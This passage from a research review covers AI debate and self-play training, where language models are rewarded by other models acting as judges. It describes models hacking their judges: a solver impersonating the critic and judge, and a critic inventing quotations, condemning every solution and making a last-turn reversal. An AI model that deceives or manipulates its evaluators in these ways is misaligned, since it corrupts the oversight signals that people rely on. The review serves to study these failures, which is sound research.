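The gullible judge's accuracy is only seven points lower than the careful judge's, although it catches 2 wrong answers to the careful judge's 15. The MCC shows the difference much more clearly.

### Peak accuracy

The team compared debate with two kinds of training that used no critic. In one, the same judge scored Alice's solutions. In the other, a verifiable reward compared her answers with the known ones, which should give roughly the best result possible. The table shows peak accuracy on problems not used in training:

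| Reward | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63 |
| Judge, with debate | 74.74 |
| Known answers | 77.30 |

Debate closed part of the gap between the other two:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%.

This percentage is uncertain because training on known answers had only one run, while the other results pool three runs without a critic and four with one. If that single run's peak had been one point higher, debate would have closed 37% of the gap, and if it had been one point lower, 57%. The team also warns that its estimates of statistical confidence are too optimistic because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent.

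However, comparing peaks makes training without a critic look better than it is. Its accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. On a task without known answers, a developer could not tell when accuracy had peaked and might keep training well past that point. For such tasks, debate's stability is probably worth more than the two extra points.

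### What Alice learned without a critic

When Alice trained without her opponent, Bob, she learned to write comments in the voice of Bob or the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained such impersonations when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In response, the judge's written evaluations became superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeating her steps.

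In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary always types the top letter. Given only that letter 8 has been typed by lunch, the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. She then wrote that Bob found no flaws and that the judge found the solution easy to follow, and the judge accepted the answer.

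Alice had assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon's typing. A critic could have pointed out in one sentence that the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or that the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and adding these up over all 128 possible sets of remaining letters gives 704.

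Bob sometimes did that in the debate runs. Another problem asked for the smallest possible product of two expressions that add up to 8. Alice found a lower bound for one expression, assumed the expression could reach it and calculated a product of about 15.86. Bob correctly objected that a certain cubic equation has only one real root at this value, whereas the problem requires three, and the judge ruled against Alice. The true minimum is about 15.97.

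Models also seem to generalise hacking the judge more easily than mathematics. With only a fifth of the training problems, the model without a critic learned to exploit the judge sooner. Training on known answers also produced a much larger gap in reward between training problems and new ones than training on the judge's votes did. This is probably because a trick that fools the judge works on nearly any problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the model a trick that it then uses on the rest.

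### The critic hacks the judge too

Bob has an incentive to exploit the same judge. In preliminary runs without a limit on his visible output, he won by writing long critiques, and accuracy collapsed. The team expects this outcome by default with current models and judges, so the method depends on the word limit, which keeps the game balanced by giving Bob less room for rhetoric. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar peak accuracy.

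Bob was still dishonest under the limit. He found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also objected to harmless ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that he used bold text and capitals and insisted that a flaw was catastrophic. They attribute his advantage to moving second, since he can fit his critique to Alice's solution while she must prepare for any critique. A short limit may also prevent him from explaining a subtle error properly, so the judge could miss it.

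To find out what limited Bob, the team trained him separately on solutions by a frozen Alice, using the known answers in his reward. He learned to say whether a solution was correct when that was his only task, and did it well, but he improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. He could evidently recognise many errors but had trouble persuading the judge. The judge may be hard to sway, or its votes may be too noisy to learn from.

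*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the judge in models without debate training. On programming and logic tasks, a critic improved the verdicts in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and only if the judge checked the critic's claims. Training a critic to be more persuasive could make the judge less likely to check them.

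### A weaker judge and a right of reply

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. It could rarely solve a problem itself, so it had to rely on what the debaters wrote. Alice hacked this judge faster than the stronger one. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting Alice reply to the critique slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy came close to that of the two-turn debate with the stronger judge. Preliminary runs with the stronger judge showed no benefit from a reply.

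The debaters' behaviour was less encouraging than these results. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely accused her of misreading the problem and put his claims in bold and capitals. In the two-turn version, the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, she used the same kind of emphasis and accused Bob in turn, but the judge focused more on the mathematics.

The extra turn also changes who speaks last. The judge may have benefited from the content of Alice's reply, or the reply may only have offset Bob's advantage. The experiment does not separate these effects, but a fourth turn for Bob would help distinguish them.

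### Prompts to mislead

In another test, Alice's instructions were to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first she obeyed, sometimes clumsily. In one solution she wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Another problem was to find the smallest whole number n such that n and its second to eighth roots are all different when rounded down. Her calculation found no solution, but she then answered 1,024. This is wrong because the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2, and the correct answer is 4,096. The judge rejected her answer, but only after a long analysis in which it miscalculated the eighth root.

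During training, Alice learned to ignore the prompt and solve the problems. With the stronger judge, her peak accuracy recovered to about the level reached with the normal prompt. This happened with and without Bob, so it shows that the judge's votes favoured correct solutions early in training, but it is little evidence about the effect of debate. Without Bob, Alice later hacked the judge, as she had with the normal prompt.

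With the weaker judge, the team also told Bob to argue for the wrong verdict by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. Alice's peak accuracy was still about the same as in an ordinary debate, but the judge's verdicts were worse because Bob kept inventing errors. His reward opposed only the instruction to defend wrong solutions, which lost him votes, while successful attacks on correct solutions still earned them.

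The team calls this a relatively mild test because a prompt is easier to unlearn than a tendency that earlier training has built into the weights. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win. Two models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before a model develops such tendencies.

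### Old checkpoints against new ones

A steady win rate can hide cycling, so the team saved copies of the model during training and had each Alice debate Bobs from 5% of the training run earlier and 5% later.

Later versions of Alice won more often against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of Bob did better against a fixed Alice for roughly the first 25%. Neither improved consistently after those points. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time as Alice's progress, and the team saw no clear cycling.

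When players cycle as in matching pennies, a newer player tends to beat a slightly older opponent even though no player improves overall. The flat results late in training are therefore evidence against rapid cycling. A slow cycle could still go unnoticed, because strategies might change very little over 5% of a run. Matching the last Alice against Bobs from throughout training would be a stronger test.

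### Variants that failed

Two simpler remedies without a critic did worse than the ordinary judge reward. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and gave a reward of 1 to the better one and 0 to the other. Alice hacked this reward faster because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. When both solutions are wrong, one still earns full reward, possibly for style alone.

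In the second, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. The team suspects that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

Neither preliminary debates that allowed draws nor debates with a frozen critic did better than training without a critic. The team concludes that Bob must train alongside Alice. This is plausible, since a frozen critic cannot adapt to her new tricks. But the team gives few details about these runs, and in another group's experiment the trained critic learned to mislead the judge.

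Training Bob has drawbacks. Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, and each debate requires more text than a solution alone. Because the two roles share weights, they may also have interfered with each other. The team does not know why accuracy levelled off below what training on known answers achieved.

The team tested only competition mathematics and graded only the final answer, so a solution could count as correct despite faulty reasoning. This rule also made the judge's task harder, because if Bob exposed a faulty step, the judge still had to work out whether the final answer happened to be right. Debate is supposed to spare the judge that work by narrowing the dispute to a single step.

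In mathematics, both sides can also appeal to something definite. When they debate the quality of an essay or a research plan, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a confident one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to try such tasks next. Because these tasks have no answer key, they may use the verdicts of a stronger model that takes no part in training. That would measure whether debate brings a weak judge's verdicts closer to the stronger model's, but it would not detect errors that the two models share.

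## Debate in which the critic learned to mislead the judge

In DeepMind's experiment, a strict word limit kept the critic from overwhelming the judge. In another debate experiment from 2026, Lennie Wells and colleagues let the critic write much more. The model's solutions still improved, but the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct ones.

### Two turns or four

A proposer solves a mathematics problem, a critic attacks the solution, and a frozen judge decides whether the solution is valid. In the two-turn version, the judge rules right after the critique. In the four-turn version, the proposer replies to the critique and the critic responds before the judge rules. The critic speaks last in both versions. Qwen3-30B-A3B plays both proposer and critic. The problems come from the two hardest of the five levels in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. One set of runs used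 a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, and another used the model the debaters started from.

Two kinds of run had no critic. Wells and colleagues expected the worst results when the judge alone rewarded the proposer, and the best when the reward came from comparing answers with the known ones.

Each training step uses 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems. The update is a policy gradient weighted by the probability ratio ρ. A debater's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward for the same role across the eight debates on that problem.

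If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and the proposer wins two of the eight debates, its mean reward is −0.5. Its advantage is then +1.5 in the debates it won and −0.5 in the others. The critic's mean reward is +0.5, so its advantage is −1.5 in the debates it lost and +0.5 in those it won. The two advantages are opposites in every debate, so the critic gets as much credit for facing a poor solution as for writing a good critique. This doesn't bias the update, but it adds noise that DeepMind's method avoids by comparing several critiques of one solution.

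A four-turn debate takes about 4,500 generated tokens. At the prices Wells and colleagues paid, a training step cost about $2.50 and a run of 100 steps about $250. More than half of that went to computing gradients. Running four versions three times each would cost about $3,000.

### Better solutions and worse verdicts

With the weak judge, both versions of debate raised the proposer's accuracy on new problems to between the levels reached by the two kinds of runs without a critic, as the team had predicted. With the Qwen judge, all the runs improved by about the same amount. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, which left little for a critic to add.

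In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, however, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's accuracy also fell, but more slowly and by less.

Transcripts showed that the critic misled the judge by learning to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, typically as incomplete or not a full proof. That charge is hard to answer, since a short solution to a problem that asks only for a number is rarely a complete proof. In the four-turn version, the critic also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer nothing to rebut. It then declared the solution wrong in its last message, when the proposer could no longer reply.

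The main plots show a single random seed, though Wells and colleagues report that other runs looked similar. They also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on those for the critic-free baseline. The ranking of the runs is therefore weak evidence that debate helped the proposer. The critic's behaviour is better established, because it appeared with both judges and is plain in the transcripts.

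### How a losing proposer can improve

It seems odd that a proposer should get better at mathematics while the judge rejects most of its correct work. The baseline explains it. Let p be the model's chance of solving a problem, a the chance that the judge accepts a right solution after the debate, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The mean reward is b + p(a − b), so

average advantage of a right solution = (1 − p)(a − b),

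average advantage of a wrong solution = −p(a − b).

For a given p, the average update depends only on the gap between a and b. With p = 0.5, a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, right solutions average +0.075 and wrong ones −0.075. Acceptance rates of 0.95 and 0.8 would give the same numbers. A critic that lowers both acceptance rates by the same amount therefore leaves the average update unchanged.

The share of correct verdicts can therefore make a useful judge look bad, as well as making a gullible one look good. If 90% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts 20% of right solutions (a = 0.2) and 5% of wrong ones (b = 0.05) gives the correct verdict only 27.5% of the time, but it still pushes the proposer towards right answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, compares such a judge to an imperfect reward model, which can improve a policy as long as it is informative on average.

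This has a limit. With an overall acceptance rate of 12.5%, as in the example, the judge rejects all eight solutions to a problem about a third of the time, and those groups contribute nothing to the proposer's learning. A critic that could get every solution rejected would stop the proposer from learning. The proposer's accuracy was still rising in these runs, so the critic had not reached that point.

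### Honesty, the last word and other suspects

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, with no reward for honesty, and it always speaks last. But DeepMind's two-turn debate had both features, and its judge held up. Several other things differed:

| | Wells and colleagues | DeepMind, two turns |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for an honest critic | none | none |
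| Last speaker | critic | critic |
| Length of a critique | up to 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Private reasoning | up to 768 tokens | no limit |
| Problems solved before training | most, given enough reasoning | just under two thirds |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B or the debaters' starting model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |

The evidence is strongest for length, because DeepMind varied it separately and accuracy collapsed when there was no limit. With a 150-word limit, the critic was more aggressive than at lower limits and occasionally dominated the game, though accuracy stayed stable. A cap of 768 tokens allows about 570 words of ordinary prose, nearly four times DeepMind's loosest limit. Short critiques can also deceive, as when the critic invented quotations in DeepMind's runs with a weak judge.

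The weaker judge deteriorated faster in both experiments, but even the Qwen judge, which started out nearly perfect, slowly got worse. Judge strength therefore seems to affect the speed of the decline more than its direction.

When the problems are easier, more of the critic's possible wins depend on misleading the judge, because that is the only way to win against a right solution. If nine solutions in ten are right, nine in ten of its possible wins require deception, compared with about two in three for DeepMind's model at the start of training. The DeepMind team points out that the Qwen model had largely mastered its problems before training, both as a solver and as a judge. The team suspects that this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The limit would have produced more wrong solutions for the critic to attack, but it also left the critic less room to find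 the errors. A critic that hasn't found an error can still insist there is one. Longer reasoning doesn't solve this, though, because DeepMind's critic bluffed even though it could reason privately at any length.

All these conditions changed at once, along with the models and the training software. DeepMind also cut the learning rate for its debate runs to a quarter to keep them stable. Repeating the Qwen runs with a 100-word limit on critiques would be the simplest way to separate the causes.

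Having the last word probably did help the critic mislead the judge, because the late reversal works only if the critic has a turn after the proposer's reply. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used simultaneous turns throughout, because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. Its debaters had no debate training, and the effect of reading a debate still depended on the judge. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. So removing the last word doesn't guarantee that a debate will help a model judge.

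The other suggested fix is to penalize the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a critique is groundless. If the same weak judge decides whether it is, the proposer has a reason to call every critique groundless and gains the advantage the critic used to have.

### Does the critic need training?

Since training taught this critic to deceive, an untrained one might be safer. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment studied this question without training any model, imitating training with best-of-N selection, in which many messages are sampled and those that score best are favoured. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for a total of about 52,500 messages and $500 per problem. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B in the main experiments, was asked whether the solution was correct. Each debate's score was the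 probability the judge gave to "yes" as the next word.

If N answers are ranked by score, with k = N for the best, then drawing n of them with replacement and keeping the highest selects the answer at rank k with probability

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n.

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top answer has an 18% chance of being chosen, up from 2% for a single random draw. Raising n simulates harder training, and the formula allows a different n for each role without new samples.

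The critic's selection sits inside the proposer's. Each solution gets a value based on its critiques, and the proposer then favours the solutions with the highest values. Here is an invented case with three critiques each:

| Solution | Judge's score after each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The argument for strengthening the critic is that the judge can't tell a right solution from a wrong one after an average critique, but the most damaging critique exposes the wrong one. This argument fails if a misleading critique can make the right solution look just as bad.

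Gould and colleagues used 28 problems from programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs. When they selected solutions by the judge's score alone, the programming solutions won more often but were less often correct. Adding a critic whose messages were not selected removed this effect. Also selecting the critic's strongest messages barely changed accuracy in any of the three areas. In a follow-up analysis, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's score over many of them, which makes the score less noisy. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except in programming debates with a rebuttal.

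One of the study's examples shows what such selection favours. A token starts at the centre of a tree with N arms of length M and moves at random, and a program must compute the expected number of steps until the token has visited every point. The proposed formula was N·M·(N·M + N − 1). In a weak critique, the calculation for two arms of length 1 gave 6 steps, which matched the formula. In a strong critique, the calculation for the same case gave 4, which was presented as refuting the formula, and the judge's score for the solution fell to zero. The study presents this as a successful counterexample.

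The correct value is 5. The token reaches one end of the path in one step, then takes 4 steps on average to cross the path's length of 2 to the other end. So the formula is wrong, but the critique that convinced the judge of this also contained a miscalculation. Selecting critiques by the judge's score rewarded a confident contradiction whose conclusion happened to be correct.

The finding that a stronger critic adds nothing has two large limits. With so few problems, the method can't detect small gains. The method also selects messages separately for each problem, so it can't produce a habit that works on all of them, such as condemning every solution or saving the attack for last. The study therefore doesn't test the main danger of training a critic, and it may also miss the main benefit, because a proposer that trains for long enough could learn to exploit an untrained critic. Gould and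 colleagues suggest that a trained critic may matter only then.

DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest the opposite, since frozen critics did no better than no critic. *RLAC* (2025) describes in more detail what happens to a frozen critic. In RLAC, the critic names one fault, such as a false fact in a biography or a test case that a program will fail, and an outside validator checks the claim. If the fault is real, the critic gets 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both train on preferences between good and bad outputs. The critic therefore has a reason not to accuse correct answers, an incentive that Wells and colleagues found missing.

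In programming, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the generator learned to avoid the faults the critic looked for. When the critic kept training, the share stayed above 39%. The final programs solved 92.1% of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, compared with 91.5% before training. The difference between the two critics is only two of the benchmark's 164 problems.

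The model wrote 17.8 correct and 3.8 false facts per biography with a frozen critic, and 21.6 correct and 4.8 false with a trained one. The proportion of correct facts was almost the same, but with the frozen critic the model had partly learned to write less. Replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones did more damage than freezing the critic and left the model slightly less accurate than before training.

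A cooperative critic can also fall out of date. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), a critic advises a model that searches for information. On one retrieval task, advice from a critic trained alongside the current model raised the model's success rate by 13.9 points, while advice from a critic trained with an earlier version raised it by 2.0 points. This critic is rewarded for helping, so the result is weak evidence about opponents, but it is consistent with the idea that a critic needs updating as the model it reads changes.

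These findings are compatible. An ordinary critic may be enough while the proposer is under light pressure, but become less useful as the proposer adapts to it. Continued training keeps the critic useful if something reliable checks its claims, but can make it better at deceiving if the only check is a weak judge. No long reinforcement-learning experiment has yet compared frozen and trained critics with the same model, judge and length limits. Wells and colleagues list the frozen critic among the controls they have yet to run.

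### What the judge does with a critique

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, focuses on the judge. None of its models had debate training, and its critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. In the baseline, a proposer argued for its own solution without a critic. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often a correct verdict included the judge's own reasoning rather than just a summary of what the debaters wrote.

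| Debater and judge | Task | Gain (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

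With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. The two judges that gained nothing checked less after a critic had spoken. Their critics were also no better than they were at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues base their two conditions, a better critic and a judge that checks, on the contrast between these two pairs and the others. Both conditions failed in both of these pairs, so the data can't show that each is necessary, and five pairs is a small sample.

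Whether debate worked depended on how the critic compared with the judge. A more obvious predictor is whether the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this was true in every pair, including the two where debate failed.

In the pairs where debate helped, almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening message. Leaving out the later replies changed at most 6% of verdicts. If the same held during training, Wells and colleagues could remove the late reversal by dropping the last two turns, with little loss. It might not hold, though, because a reply by the proposer did help the weakened judge in DeepMind's experiments.

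The two conditions also help explain the results with Qwen debaters. When the judge was the debaters' own starting model, the critic began no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and debate did no better than the judge alone. The Llama judge had more to gain from a stronger critic. In the successful pairs studied by Elasky and colleagues, however, judges mostly adopted the critic's verdict and scored within three points of the critic. Adopting the verdict works when the critic is free to agree that a solution is correct. A critic trained to win calls every solution wrong, so its verdict carries no information, and a judge that adopts it without checking the argument will reject every solution, including the correct ones.

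## Self-play in which a model judges its own answers

Having a model judge its own answers during training takes the fewest resources, since it requires neither a second model nor known answers. It also removes the opponent that might point out a mistake. To find out what a model learns under these conditions, Zhou (*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, 2026) hid the correct answers from the judge and used them separately to check the model's answers.

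### A rising pass rate with flat accuracy

Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, then scored them from 0 to 1 without a reference answer. Zhou paired answers that scored at least 0.5 with lower-scoring answers to the same problem and used DPO to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. A program also checked the model's answers to 1,319 test problems against the known answers, but neither the judge nor the training used the results.

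For the four-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

Accuracy was this low because the model had to answer without reasoning first. Zhou imposed this to leave room for errors. If a is the accuracy, then

pass rate − a = (1 − a) · (share of wrong answers passed) − a · (share of right answers failed),

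so the gap can never exceed 1 − a. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points, although the judge still passed 54% of the wrong answers.

In one control, the reward came from known answers instead of the judge. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the judge's pass rate did not rise by more than that. In the other, a frozen copy of the original judge passed 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The wrong answers had therefore become more convincing, whether or not the judge had also become more lenient.

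### Plausible answers and other judges

Zhou argues that a judge reading an answer scores how plausible it looks. This works fairly well on ordinary answers because right ones tend to look more plausible. Training then favours whatever the judge passes, including wrong answers that look right. Surface tricks don't seem to explain why wrong answers passed after training, since those answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

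If the errors exploited a quirk of one judge, other models should catch them. Zhou had several models score the same answers, with these results in per cent:

| Judge | Wrong answers passed, before → after | Right answers passed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65 → 91 | 96 → 97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 → 77 | 95 → 93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 → 92 | 97 → 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 → 57 | 75 → 65 |
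| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all agree | 44 → 55 | 75 → 64 |

The errors transferred, though only weakly to Llama, which also began to reject more right answers. Requiring all three judges to agree helped less than it would have if their mistakes were independent. After training, all three passed 55% of the wrong answers, compared with the 47% that their individual error rates would predict under independence. Training directly against this panel raised the share of wrong answers it passed from 41% to 73%. The share passed by a 14-billion-parameter judge that took no part in training rose from 56% to 85%.

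### Making the judge answer first

When told to recompute the solution, the judge still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own final answer before comparing, and to pass the proposed answer only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers it passed fell to 1.2%, even though it could still see the proposed answer. A judge that works independently passes a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false passes can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here.

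Zhou attributes the improvement to the order of the steps. Extra reasoning may account for some of it. The model solves a fifth of the problems without reasoning, so it must have reasoned to commit to the right answer 97% of the time. In a repeat with a Gemma model, the judge that solved the problems itself could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write up to 256.

The remedy also requires a judge that can solve the task. Zhou had a judge choose its favourite of 16 programs for each programming problem, then compared how often the judge rated the chosen programs correct with how often they passed real tests. Having the judge commit to its own solution first narrowed the gap between these rates from 38 to 23 points for a judge with eight billion parameters. The gap grew from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

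When the independent judge supplied the training reward on GSM8K, it passed none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the hacking, but accuracy stayed flat.

A judge can also deteriorate when it shares weights with the model it scores, because any update that makes it answer "yes" more readily also raises the reward. In *Soft-SVeRL*, without safeguards, such a model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. With labelled examples, the approval penalty and repeated votes, the score rose to 77.0% after 100 steps. Training the same starting model with a separate 20-billion-parameter judge, without these safeguards, raised the score to 82.4% after 200 steps.

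### Challenger and Solver

In Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, the model also writes the questions. One Llama model with three billion parameters acts as Challenger, which sets tasks, and as Solver, which answers them. A separate reward model gives each answer a reward R(q, a). If V(q) is the average reward of the answers to question q, then

Solver's advantage = R(q, a) − V(q),

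Challenger's advantage = average V over all questions − V(q).

The Solver gains by answering better than its other attempts, and the Challenger by asking questions that the Solver answers badly. Each role's loss is minus the average of its advantage times the probability ratio, plus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. One update then minimises

total loss = Solver's loss + α · Challenger's loss,

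where α sets how much the Challenger's learning counts.

Suppose the Solver's average rewards on three questions are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The Challenger's advantages are then −0.3, 0 and +0.3. If the third question is hard but fair, some answers will be better than others and the Solver can learn from the difference. If it is nonsense, every answer scores about 0.2 and the Solver learns nothing, but the Challenger still gets +0.3.

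After 1,000 iterations, one of the Challenger's requests was to build a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. The Solver based its design on the claim that pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times the pressure at the surface, when it is actually about 11 times.

In some runs, play degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With an earlier reward model, the Solver answered most requests in Python, whether or not that was useful. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score from a frozen copy of the starting model. This copy awards up to seven points, two for a clear question and five for a helpful, well-written answer. The Solver receives the score for each answer, and the Challenger the average score for each question.

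Suppose a clear, hard question has an average reward of 0.4 and a quality score of 0.8, while a nonsensical one has 0.1 and 0.2, all on the same scale. Without the quality score, the Challenger gets −0.4 for the clear question and −0.1 for the nonsensical one, so training favors nonsense. With the score added, it gets 0.4 and 0.1, so training favors the clear question. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because a high quality score raises both roles' rewards, whether or not the question deserves it.

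Kuba and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, to measure how often GPT-4o preferred each trained model's answers to the starting model's. Ties are possible, and the starting model's win rate against itself is about 33%.

| Training | From the starting model | After GRPO on existing data |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on existing data | 40.9% | – |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
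| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

Self-play thus did about as well as training on existing questions. The further gain of 2.2 points is small enough to be due to chance, and about 1.7 points of it come from the 80 questions in the Vicuna subset, which resemble those the Challenger writes. The method is data-free only in that it uses no existing questions, since its reward model was trained on preference data.

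### Which questions should pay?

Other methods change the Challenger's reward so that impossible questions earn nothing. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, compare several. Leaving out penalties for repetition, two of them give these rewards:

| Solver's success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
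| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A Challenger can still exploit its reward. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) points out that the Challenger has a dominant strategy if it can write questions whose success rate stays at the ideal level whatever the Solver does. For example, asking for the result of a hidden coin toss would earn the full R-Zero reward indefinitely, but the Solver would never improve.

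Rejecting bad questions may matter more than fine-tuning the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write short Python programs and predict their output. A filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to 67–71%, even when the model's predictions were rewarded only for agreeing with each other. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations of rewards, including those that used the true outputs. The training data had filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or on display settings.

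Pu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a toy language where every program has one definite output. Without a filter, a Solver rewarded for true outputs stayed near its starting accuracy, but one rewarded for agreement still collapsed. The filter relies on running the programs, so the successful runs always had outside checks.

For questions with no checkable answer, a fixed judge limits the Solver, which stops learning once the judge can't tell its better answers from its worse ones. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) also trains the judge, using pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced rather than by the judge's own scores. The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's answer to the same question, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one written in a single attempt. Performance kept improving for at least ten iterations, while the competing methods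 declined after two. However, the higher-ranked answer may not be better. Assembled answers are probably longer, for instance, so the judge could learn to reward length.

### A small supply of true answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, asked a model "Is the answer correct?" about its own solutions and used the logarithm of the probability of "yes" as the reward. The model could reason before answering, unlike in Zhou's main experiment. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when training used known answers.

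When Rentschler and Roberts kept training, the reward continued to rise, but accuracy eventually collapsed. High accuracy therefore protects only temporarily. Zhou's limit of 1 − a still holds at every moment, but it rises as accuracy falls. Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse.

In one problem, a customer had ordered two burgers at $3.20, two portions of fries at $1.90 and two milkshakes at $2.40, and needed to spend $18 for free delivery. The order comes to $15, so the customer needed to spend $3 more. In its hacked solution, the model gave the answer 12 before doing any work, wrongly added the prices up to $18 and wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. In other solutions, it told the evaluator that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

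Rentschler and Roberts next showed the evaluator the true answers for a fraction of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when that fraction was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. They suggest that the true answers keep the evaluator's notion of correctness from drifting, but the update never trains the evaluator's verdicts directly.

A simpler explanation is that the reward uses the logarithm of the evaluator's probability. Suppose the evaluator gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 after an honest right answer and 0.99 after a wrong answer that uses a trick. The trick then adds 0.095 to the reward. If the evaluator knows the true answer, the wrong answer might get a probability of only 0.001 while a right one gets 0.99, which lowers the reward by 6.9. With true answers on 10% of problems, the trick gains 0.086 and loses 0.69 on average, so it lowers the reward overall. With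 true answers on 1%, it gains 0.094 and loses 0.069, so it raises the reward slightly. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a rare check can outweigh a frequent small gain.

Yu and colleagues also found that a small amount of human data helps. They give their Challenger up to five human-written examples before it writes a question, and they train the Solver on human examples too. With R-Zero, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7% over nine benchmarks. Adding 1% of a 232,000-example collection raised the average to 55.1%, and adding 5% raised it to 56.7%. Part of the gain may come from training on good examples.

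### When both agents gain from a mistake

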